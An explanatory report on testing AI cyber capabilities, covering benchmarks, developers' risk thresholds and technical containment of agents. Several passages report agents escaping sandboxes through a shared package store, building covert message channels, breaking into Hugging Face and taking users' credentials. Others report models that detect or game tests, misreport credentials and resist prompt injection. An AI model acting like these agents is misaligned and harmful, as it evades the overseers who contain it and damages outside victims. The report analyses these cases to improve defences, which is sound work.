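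The figures for Zero Energy greatly weaken this argument. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which would pay the same tester for less than two hours, and one of GPT-6 Astra cost $429, enough for just over four hours. A person probably could not break into a network with no planted weakness in that time. The agent also cost about $2.30 per million tokens and did not need repeat runs.

These costs cover only use of the model. An attacker would also have to pay for the surrounding software and for a way to stay hidden, and could not normally buy GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. A skilled person may still be cheaper for jobs that require judgement about a particular victim, which neither range tests.

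### Time horizons

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and a time horizon is an attempt to put them on one scale. Evaluators collect tasks of different lengths, find out how long people need for each, and record how often an agent succeeds. Longer tasks are usually harder, so success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. In a simple version, the chance of success is

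p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's time horizon. An agent with a horizon of four hours would then complete half of all four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The real curve may be steeper or flatter. The horizon also says nothing about how long the agent itself works, which may be a few minutes.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) applied this measure to a public hacking competition in March 2025, with 8,129 human teams. The best AI agent finished in the top 10% of all teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge. The estimated horizon was about one hour.

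That one-hour horizon was measured against the median participant. Experts solve the same puzzles faster, so the same AI would have had a shorter horizon if measured against them. Two published horizons are comparable only if they were measured against similar groups of people.

The 2025 figure is now badly out of date, but the newer ranges cannot replace it. On the simple curve above, finishing a 20-hour task in three of ten attempts implies a horizon of about nine hours, and six of ten implies 30 hours, so three more successes would more than triple the estimate. A proper estimate needs many long tasks, which are expensive because somebody has to build each one and time people on it. Tasks that an agent always completes do not help, since they show only that its horizon is longer than the task.

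### Uplift studies

All of these tests measure what an agent can do alone. A human uplift study instead measures how much an AI system increases a person's success, speed or scale compared with working without it. Researchers usually recruit people of similar skill, give a random half of them access to the model, and set everyone the same task, such as breaking into a simulated company's network.

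Suppose 40 computer science students try to break into a copy of the network at Tarnbrook, the invented pump company, and half of them can use the model. Eight of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with two of the 20 without it. The uplift is 30 percentage points, or a fourfold increase in the success rate. But even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. A convincing study needs more people, and hiring each of them for several days is expensive.

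The result also depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. The uplift will look much larger if its members have only a textbook than if they have a search engine and last year's model, and the second comparison is closer to measuring what a new release adds. The participants' skill matters too. A model may let a novice do something for the first time, while it mainly makes an expert faster, so an average over both groups would not accurately describe either.

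AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy, as Zorz notes, but it suggested that a person steering the agent could improve on the results. If a model can finish an intrusion alone, an uplift study of novices now tests only whether they can get the agent running and recognise what it has found. A study with experts would be more useful because it could show whether a person and an agent together can finish an intrusion that neither could finish alone.

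### Getting the most out of a model

A model can fail a test because the evaluators gave it too little time or inadequate tools. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it can change results a great deal.

The token budget matters most for the newest models. On The Last Ones, older models such as GPT-4o stopped improving early, while Mythos Preview and a version of GPT-5.5 improved steeply beyond a million tokens, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast when they extended the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all its successes within 30 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview kept adding more well after two hours.

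How well a model attacks also depends on the software around it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for a better harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. AgentFlow greatly improved the results of an open-weight model. One way to find such improvements is to let independent teams design their own agents, as the 2025 competition did.

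Models sometimes fail tasks for reasons other than a lack of skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, although the researchers used special access that removes the usual filters. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, apparently because it often gave up after judging a flaw impossible to exploit. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. An attacker with better prompts might have got better results from Opus 4.7.

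A success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. Twelve successes on Zero Energy prove that GPT-6.2 Astra can complete it, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it could not with the tools and budget AISI gave it.

Safety measures may now lower some scores. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened the limits on its agents' internet access after the July incident. The change was necessary, but an attacker's agent can still look things up online, so tests under the new rules may underestimate what it can do.

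### Leaked solutions and exhausted tests

Old flaws are a poor test of a model's ability, because the model may have seen the solutions in training. Another benchmark, ExploitBench, consists of 20 serious flaws in 13 releases of Chrome, according to the security company MindFort. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but noze reports that the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

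Memorised solutions could account for much of that drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Chrome's developers have had more time to add defences to recent versions, and people may have chosen the original 20 partly because they were already known to be exploitable. The 39% is the better guide to what the model can do with a recently published flaw, and it is high enough to worry about.

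Wang and colleagues took some precautions against leaked answers. Most ExploitGym tasks have no complete published solution, and the judges reject runs that merely reproduce a known exploit. One of the flaws that GPT-5.4 exploited became known only after the model's training data ended, so it can't have remembered that answer. But the lack of solutions also means that nobody knows which tasks are impossible.

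Agents can also look for ways to cheat during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A score from such a run means little unless somebody reads the transcripts.

A test can no longer measure further progress once models get full marks, even if they do so without cheating. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's separate tasks in simulated network attack and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A better model cannot score higher on these tasks. Zero Energy, which took five months to build, had this problem from the start, because two models solved it the first time AISI tried them. It can still distinguish these two from weaker models, such as open-weight ones.

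### The missing defenders

In The Last Ones, an agent could set off any number of alarms without penalty. Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody to respond to alarms. Neither range can therefore measure how often a model's attack would succeed against a company whose staff watch for intrusions and respond to them.

Some evidence suggests that stealth is improving more slowly than other skills. In Irregular's tests of how well models evade detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, though the newer model was clearly better at breaking in. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports a similar view from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that attacks by the models it considered were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

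An active defender may greatly reduce the success of AI attacks. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes tests in which an automated defender closed connections and changed rules while AI agents attacked. The attackers' success rate fell to 0% in the best set-up for the defender, but only to 55% in the worst. Alias Robotics promotes its own defensive software in the same article, so outsiders should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the results.

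The consulting firm Booz Allen has tried to build a measure closer to real operations. Its Cyber Weapon Index rates how well a model finds vulnerabilities in finished programs without seeing their source code, and how well it carries out an operation in a live environment. The scores come from network traffic and computer logs rather than the model's own account. This is sensible because, during the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude reported credentials that did not work. But Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it gains if the threat looks serious, and it presents the index alongside an argument that the country must keep a defensive advantage.

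### When a model suspects a test

Test results are also less reliable if the model detects that it is being evaluated. It could deliberately do badly to appear harmless, and its low score would then be poor evidence of what it could do for an attacker who had persuaded it to try.

A model that suspects its targets are simulated may also take steps it would otherwise refuse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5, for example, convinced itself that the real systems it was attacking were simulated. A test score obtained under that belief is a fair measure of the model's skill but doesn't reliably predict how it would behave in real use.

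A model in a cyber range has many reasons to suspect that it is being tested: the company is unknown, the network has no staff, and the goal is a single password. A more realistic range would reduce that suspicion, but it could also make it harder for an agent to tell a permitted target from a real one. AISI and Anthropic have already seen the consequences of this confusion.

A model that suspects it is being tested can fail on purpose, but it cannot succeed at a break-in beyond its skill unless it cheats and the scorer misses it. The successes on Zero Energy are therefore good evidence of ability, whatever the models believed. Good results are more doubtful in tests of whether an agent will stay within its instructions, because the agent may be complying only because it suspects a test.

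### From a score to a real attack

In a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, the research group Epoch AI reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet the release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. The sceptics argue that if the scores meant what Anthropic implied, the damage should have been visible.

The objection somewhat weakens predictions of immediate disaster. But the scores came from models tested without their filters, which were on in the public version of GPT-5.5. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88% of the ExploitGym tasks, and the agent made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Attackers also need time to adopt new methods, and several governments did report more AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

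Scores with the filters off are a more direct guide to open-weight models, because anyone can run such a model without its supplier's filters. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Kimi K3 completed one run in ten, but criminals can get it, so it may be of more practical use to them than a model that completed twelve runs in twelve but is unavailable to them.

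The hardest tests can also make weaker models look safer than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, yet it powered some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a real company with people defending it. Most intruders do not need to defeat a network like Zero Energy. Tarnbrook is much more like The Last Ones because it has an order portal that nobody has updated and an administrator's password in a settings file.

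## How do test results become a judgement of risk?

A test score shows what a model did on one set of tasks. Before a release, the developer has to judge how much harm the model could do outside the tests, which also depends on who would use it, whom they would attack and what holds them back now. Developers make this judgement through threat modelling, a computer security method of working out in advance how an attack might happen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out the usual practice in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026).

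### From an attacker to a safeguard

The assessor begins with a scenario that names an attacker and a target, and describes the attackers' skills and resources, the weaknesses they could use and the damage they would do. "Criminals attack a company" is too vague to test. Assessors take scenarios from expert workshops and from past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. In the example of Tarnbrook, the invented pump company, the attackers are three criminals who can write a convincing phishing email but not an exploit. They want to steal the company's drawings and demand a ransom.

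The next task is to find the step that limits them most. Suppose they have a 50% chance of getting into an employee's account, then a 10% chance of gaining an administrator's permissions (privilege escalation), a 60% chance of reaching the file server and a 90% chance of getting the drawings out. Their overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 2.7%. An AI model that made the last step certain would raise this only to 3%, but a model that raised the chance of privilege escalation from 10% to 50% would raise the overall chance to 13.5%. A test of privilege escalation is therefore much more informative about the risk to Tarnbrook than a test of copying files.

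For their 2025 framework for evaluating cyberattack capabilities, Google DeepMind researchers looked for bottlenecks in real attacks. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, reduced them to seven typical patterns, and identified the stages where AI could most reduce the resources attackers need. They found that existing tests neglected how attackers hide and keep their access. This gap remains, since even the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range had nobody looking for the intruder.

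The assessor then estimates what the model changes at the bottleneck. The Forum recommends asking whether the model does the job significantly better than whatever attackers can already get. It lists five jobs to check: planning an attack, finding a new zero-day, writing complex malware, escalating privileges and attacking a hardened target from start to finish. (A hardened target is one whose owner has closed the usual weaknesses.)

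A new model's estimated added risk depends on what it is compared with. If the criminals can already download an open-weight model that gives them a 40% chance at the second step, their overall chance is 10.8% before the new model comes out. The new model then adds less than three percentage points. A developer that always compares with last year's models could find every release acceptable while the total risk rose fivefold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, partly avoids this problem. When OpenAI chooses which kinds of risk to track, its baseline is what people could do without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021.

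The fourth step is to compare the estimate with a threshold that the developer set in advance. Some thresholds are based on the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A threshold for risk itself would be more direct, but nobody can estimate risk reliably. Most developers therefore use capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, but says it is unclear which combination is enough.

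Finally, the developer decides on protections, which should make the bottleneck hard again. Against Tarnbrook's criminals, a filter that blocks help with privilege escalation is far more useful than one that blocks help with wording the ransom demand.

### Where developers draw the line

The table gives OpenAI's two cyber thresholds from its framework, and Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds as the Frontier Model Forum listed them in February 2026. The consequences for Google DeepMind and Anthropic come from their 2025 policies.

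| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation | Security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
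| OpenAI, Critical | Produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems with nobody's help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with "high impact cyber attacks" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A review of the safeguards before release |
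| Anthropic, cyber operations | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Further investigation, with no fixed set of protections |

OpenAI's thresholds are mainly about autonomy and the strength of the target. Google DeepMind's threshold is about harm, so it depends on how many attackers would use the model and how well their victims defend themselves. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, also had a separate threshold for autonomy, but the Forum's list includes only the one for uplift. Anthropic's threshold covers both uplift and automation. Its emphasis on "destructive" attacks fits espionage badly, although its examples include large network intrusions that are hard to detect.

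The same model could therefore exceed one company's risk threshold but not another's. An agent that broke into thousands of poorly protected companies might add severe harm by Google DeepMind's measure without attacking a hardened target. Other members of the Forum use different thresholds. Amazon asks whether a model would let someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta asks, among other things, whether a model could take over a fully updated, company-sized network that follows best practice.

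Much of this wording leaves room for judgement. The Forum points out that there is no agreement on what counts as "significant" uplift or as best practice in security. It also notes that the frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally leave out what state hackers could do with a model, though they may be able to cause the greatest harm.

All these thresholds are meant for disasters. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The theft of $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 falls far short of that, as does every other attack described so far. A low rating can therefore be correct even if a model is very useful to ordinary thieves.

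### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe cyber risks, even without safeguards. Ten months later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but applied the protections because it could not rule this out.

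In August, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the next risk level, Critical. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but Astra, a model still in development, did much better in new tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and GPT-6 Astra was released two days later.

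OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes the main evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They monitored the work for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

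In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges and none on a fully hardened target.

It is debatable whether this amounts to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI does not give a number. A browser and an operating system run on a great many machines, but they are only two products, and Irregular's failures are further evidence against "many". OpenAI still seems to have been right to give the higher rating, because a late rating could do far more damage than an early one. Later evidence fits the second half of the definition better. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's agents, given only a goal, took over the institute's hardest range. The institute considered this evidence for the Critical rating of both GPT-6 Astra and its successor,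 GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rating affected which safeguards a model received. On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High. It gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models, without the extra ones it had built for Astra.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Much of the work on Astra had stopped, but some training and testing continued under stricter controls. The large run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed the rating.

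This is defensible under the framework's wording, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI had written new requirements by the time it formally rated Astra as Critical. But it chose both the date of the rating and the standard that would end the halt. A rule that leaves both choices to the company does not guarantee much of a pause, even if OpenAI behaved responsibly this time.

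### Putting a number on the risk

A threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect or which protection would prevent most of it. The French non-profit SaferAI tried to estimate this in 2025. It built nine quantitative models, each for a different kind of cyberattack, and divided each attack into steps taken from the ATT&CK catalogue. For each attack, it estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does.

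Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate how scores on two hacking benchmarks translate into effects on real attacks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise. SaferAI also had language models play the part of experts, which is much cheaper, but their estimates may not be reliable.

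The estimates feed into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. Suppose a benchmark score implies a 40% chance that a model can write the exploit that Tarnbrook's criminals need. They gain an administrator's permissions half the time with the exploit and 10% of the time without it. Their overall chance of gaining those permissions is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%.

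Every input is uncertain, so the experts give a range for each one. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a random value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses. SaferAI found that AI increased the risk across its scenarios, though how it did so differed between attacks.

The following example is purely illustrative, with invented figures for attacks on small manufacturers. It uses the formula

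yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

| Factor | Without the AI model | With it | Yearly loss if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | $7.5 million |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 20 | $20 million |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | $10 million |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | $6 million |

The loss is $5 million a year without the AI model and $72 million, or 14.4 times as much, if all four factors change. The number of attempts accounts for the largest part of the increase, because an agent lets each criminal attack four times as often. If a test had measured only the chance of success, the estimated loss would only have doubled.

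Some factors make the estimate more uncertain than others. Suppose experts think there could be between 10 and 40 attempts a year, which puts the loss between $36 million and $144 million. They may know far less about damage. If a typical success could cost between $60,000 and $6 million, the loss ranges from $7.2 million to $720 million.

A range that wide also raises the average. If damage follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of $600,000 and 5% of cases beyond each end of the range, the average damage is about $1.6 million. A few very expensive attacks raise it well above the median. The expected yearly loss then rises from $72 million to about $190 million, even though the estimate for a typical attack has not changed.

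Errors in the factors also multiply, so if the experts overestimate each of the four by 50%, the result is about five times the true value. The factors may not be independent, because defenders will learn what to look for as attempts increase, and they can use the same AI model to fix their systems. The formula suits theft much better than espionage, because it is hard to put a price on a drone's design.

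Critics are therefore right that a total such as $72 million rests largely on guesses. Comparisons between protections are more reliable. If checks on new accounts cut attempts from 20 to 10 a year, they halve the loss whatever the true damage per attack, because the same damage figure is used to calculate the loss with and without the checks. Outsiders can also see which guesses to dispute when the model is explicit. The phrase "significant uplift" relies on the same guesses but leaves them unstated, so nobody can check them.

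### Companies that grade themselves

The non-profit Michael Dukakis Institute sums up the most common complaint about ratings: "'Critical' is OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". It adds that nobody outside the company can tell whether the rating matches any other developer's. Everyone involved in the decision at OpenAI has some stake in releasing the model. A group of the company's leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

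The institute also credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest. The Critical rating is some evidence of good faith, since it came with delays and expensive protections, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the rating also advertises an unusually powerful product. A low rating would be a better test of a company's honesty, but outsiders see much less of the evidence behind low ratings.

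Outside testing is the best answer to this complaint. Irregular's results appear in the system card although they partly contradict the rating. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well aligned GPT-6 Astra was and how easily people could monitor it, and later tested its hacking ability on Zero Energy. As a government body, the institute has no model to sell, but it depends on developers for access to models with their filters off, and its range results came out three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. Above all, it tests what a model can do, while OpenAI's management still decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

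OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine its safeguards too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from a secure site at the company, with rules for disputes and conflicts of interest. This could improve on METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI controlled what the investigators could publish, but only if the assessors can publish a finding that would delay a release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public bodies that test models before release. Some laws already require developers to assess these risks.

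A developer can also change the thresholds. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a new provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than the rival. Even so, the provision makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on those of its least careful competitor.

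In August 2026 OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework again, just as one of its models approached the highest level. The definition of Critical that it applied to Astra in September was still the one it had published in April 2025, though the timing looks bad. OpenAI also had a good reason to revise the framework, which had not prevented the July break-in. A developer could allay much of the suspicion about such changes by rating each new model under both the old and the new rules for a year or so afterwards.

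### Attacks that nobody ordered

The formula for yearly loss starts with the number of attackers. Nobody had decided to attack Hugging Face, so that number was zero and the formula would have predicted no loss from the break-in. Threat models that start from a malicious user also leave out such cases. They lead developers to protect the public version of a model, but the agents in July were running inside OpenAI with their filters off.

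OpenAI's 2025 framework warned that a model with High cyber ability might get around sandboxes and monitoring, and it required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. But OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly training runs and its staff's use of new models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), this monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

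A better formula for such cases would replace attackers with agents. The expected loss would be the number of runs multiplied by the chance that an agent leaves its task to attack something, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the damage it causes. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about 43 per million. This estimate is rough, because many of those runs probably could not reach the internet and agents can recruit each other.

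The second factor in this formula depends on inclination, which capability tests do not measure. OpenAI therefore built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a tempting target placed nearby, to see whether agents would attack that target instead of doing the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI designed the test after the break-in and knew which behaviour to look for. Astra also mentions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it might be in a test. The system card acknowledges that a lack of failures in tests does not prove that a model is reliable elsewhere.

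OpenAI's threat model for Astra now covers both harm by malicious users and attacks that the model starts without a request from an authorised user, either after release or during development. It considers three disasters that malicious users might cause: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.

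This still leaves the problem Pachocki described. If protections depend on a capability rating, a developer that underestimates a model will also fail to protect against it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, instead proposes requiring developers to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls such rigour an aspiration for now, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

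## Which technical limits keep an agent within its authority?

Developers use risk ratings to decide how much protection a model needs. That protection has to hold even when an agent does something nobody predicted. Instructions alone aren't enough, because an agent told to stay within its task may still leave it. A network that carries traffic only to permitted machines confines the agent to those machines, whatever it tries, unless the agent finds a flaw in the network.

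The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026 relied on the weaker kind of limit, instructions in the prompt. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, points out that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but the agents could still reach the whole internet.

Clear instructions are still useful, since an agent can hardly respect a limit it hasn't been given. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from the US standards, electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), recommends them alongside technical controls. It advises developers to design those controls assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

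Suppose Tarnbrook, the invented pump company, pays a security firm to test its order portal, and the firm gives the job to an agent. The agent is allowed to try to break into the portal, but not to touch the file server, the email system or the payroll supplier whose systems the portal links to. The job requires real hacking skill, so Tarnbrook cannot rely on the agent being harmless.

### Identity and credentials

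The agent should have its own account, not a technician's login. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote the fullest official advice on this, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing every agent and its role in a register, and refusing access to any agent not on the list. Tarnbrook could then tell the agent's actions from an engineer's and cut off the agent without locking out anyone else.

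In OpenAI's research environment, many agents shared one credential for the internal package store. OpenAI found that the agents built their first message board there without exploiting a software flaw, because the credential already let them leave files for one another. OpenAI removed that credential from new work in early July, but within days agents found another way to leave messages in the store.

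An identity shows who is acting, but not whether the action is right. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then exploits the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them.

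Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do. Tarnbrook could create two fake customer accounts that work only on the portal and expire when the test ends. The portal should also check the agent's permission at every request, because permission checked only at the start can remain in force after the reason for it has gone.

Even a short-lived credential can give an agent time to do a lot. At one action every ten seconds, an agent can take 1,440 actions in four hours. Limits on an agent's own credentials also don't prevent it from using somebody else's, such as the administrator's password that a technician left in Tarnbrook's settings file. In July an OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a single public dataset. Tarnbrook therefore needs to remove old passwords and require a second proof of identity for administrators as well.

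### Networks and sandboxes

The security firm can run the agent on a machine whose only outside connection is through a gateway that allows traffic only to the portal and the model's supplier. This list of permitted destinations is called an allowlist. If the agent tries to reach the payroll supplier directly, the connection will fail regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The portal is the weak point. If the agent breaks into it, it can run commands on the portal's own machine, which can reach the file server. The gateway won't block this, because all the traffic through it still goes to a permitted address. Tarnbrook can avoid the problem by building a copy of the portal on a separate network, filling it with made-up orders and letting the agent attack that. The copy costs money and may lack a flaw that exists in the real set-up, but the agent cannot steal real drawings from it.

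OpenAI's agents escaped by a similar route, through the package store. OpenAI has since removed the store from that environment. It now blocks high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through other services, except for a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages.

A container, a common kind of sandbox, separates programs from one another but lets them share the core of one operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so it is usually harder to escape. Neither is certain to contain an agent. On 9 July, two OpenAI agents, working separately, gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. Network controls then kept one of them off the internet until it found a way through the package store.

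Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent can get through the sandbox once in a hundred attempts, and the outer firewall just as often. If these failures are independent, it gets through both once in 10,000 attempts. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package store, and the agent can exploit that store once in a hundred attempts, the second layer adds almost no protection. OpenAI now requires a separate virtual machine for high-risk code and puts independent network limits on the sandbox and on the larger system around it.

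### Separating instructions from other text

Even a well-confined agent reads whatever the portal sends back, including text typed by strangers. A customer could write in an order's notes that anyone testing the site should copy all the accounts to an outside address. A common defence against this kind of attack, called prompt injection, is an instruction hierarchy. The software marks where each piece of text came from, and the model is trained to put the developer's instructions above the user's and to treat web pages and files only as information.

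The model still has to apply this ranking correctly each time. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews older tests in which models often failed to do so. In one, injected text took control of an agent running GPT-4 in about 24% of 1,054 cases. In another test, the rate was 26 to 41%. Newer models do far better. In the test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models.

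Zero successes in 720 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the true rate may be much lower, but Tarnbrook should not give an agent access to its payment system based on such a test.

A stronger defence is to divide the work between separate roles, such as the "Reader" and "Actuator" that ASD's ACSC suggests. At Tarnbrook, the reader would open a customer's fault report but have no tools, and could reply only by filling in a form with the pump model, the date and one of ten fault types. The actuator would book the repair from that form without seeing the customer's words. An instruction hidden in the report to email the drawings could not reach the agent that can send email.

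An attacker could still cause the wrong repair by making the reader fill in the form incorrectly. The division also suits routine jobs better than security testing. An agent testing the portal needs to read long error messages, because they often reveal the flaw, and no short form could hold everything relevant. The allowlist protects this agent better, because even if the agent obeys the note in the order, it cannot connect to the outside address.

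### Approval and its cost

Some actions within the agent's permissions could do lasting harm, such as deleting orders or emailing real customers. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to require a person's approval before high-impact actions, and to have the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. The program around the model has to enforce this by holding each such action until a person approves it, because the agent may not follow a prompt that tells it to ask first.

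Approving every action is not practical. The table is based on an agent that takes one action every ten seconds for eight hours, or 2,880 actions, and a reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each request.

| Actions that need approval | Requests from one agent | Review time for one agent | Review time for 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,880 | 24 hours | 480 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 288 | 2.4 hours | 48 hours |
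| 1 in 100 | 29 | 14 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1.5 minutes | 29 minutes |

If only one request in ten needed approval, a reviewer could in theory keep up with one agent, but would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and missed more as it went on. Fewer requests would therefore help, but would not make approval reliable. Anthropic's users rejected far more whole plans than single actions, which suggests asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions, such as which parts of the portal the agent will attack.

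Harm can also come from a series of actions that each look trivial. Reading one order is harmless, but an agent that reads 50,000 in a row has copied the customer database. A cap on how many orders an agent can read in an hour would prevent this without anyone's approval. Backups also reduce the need for approval. If Tarnbrook can restore a deleted order in five minutes, a person doesn't need to approve the deletion beforehand. Approval is then needed only for the few actions that no backup can undo. The most important of these is disclosure, because Tarnbrook can't take back a drawing once someone has seen it.

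### Records, monitoring and stopping

Tarnbrook also needs to log the agent's actions to a machine where the agent can write or delete data only through the logging program. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs updates on a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

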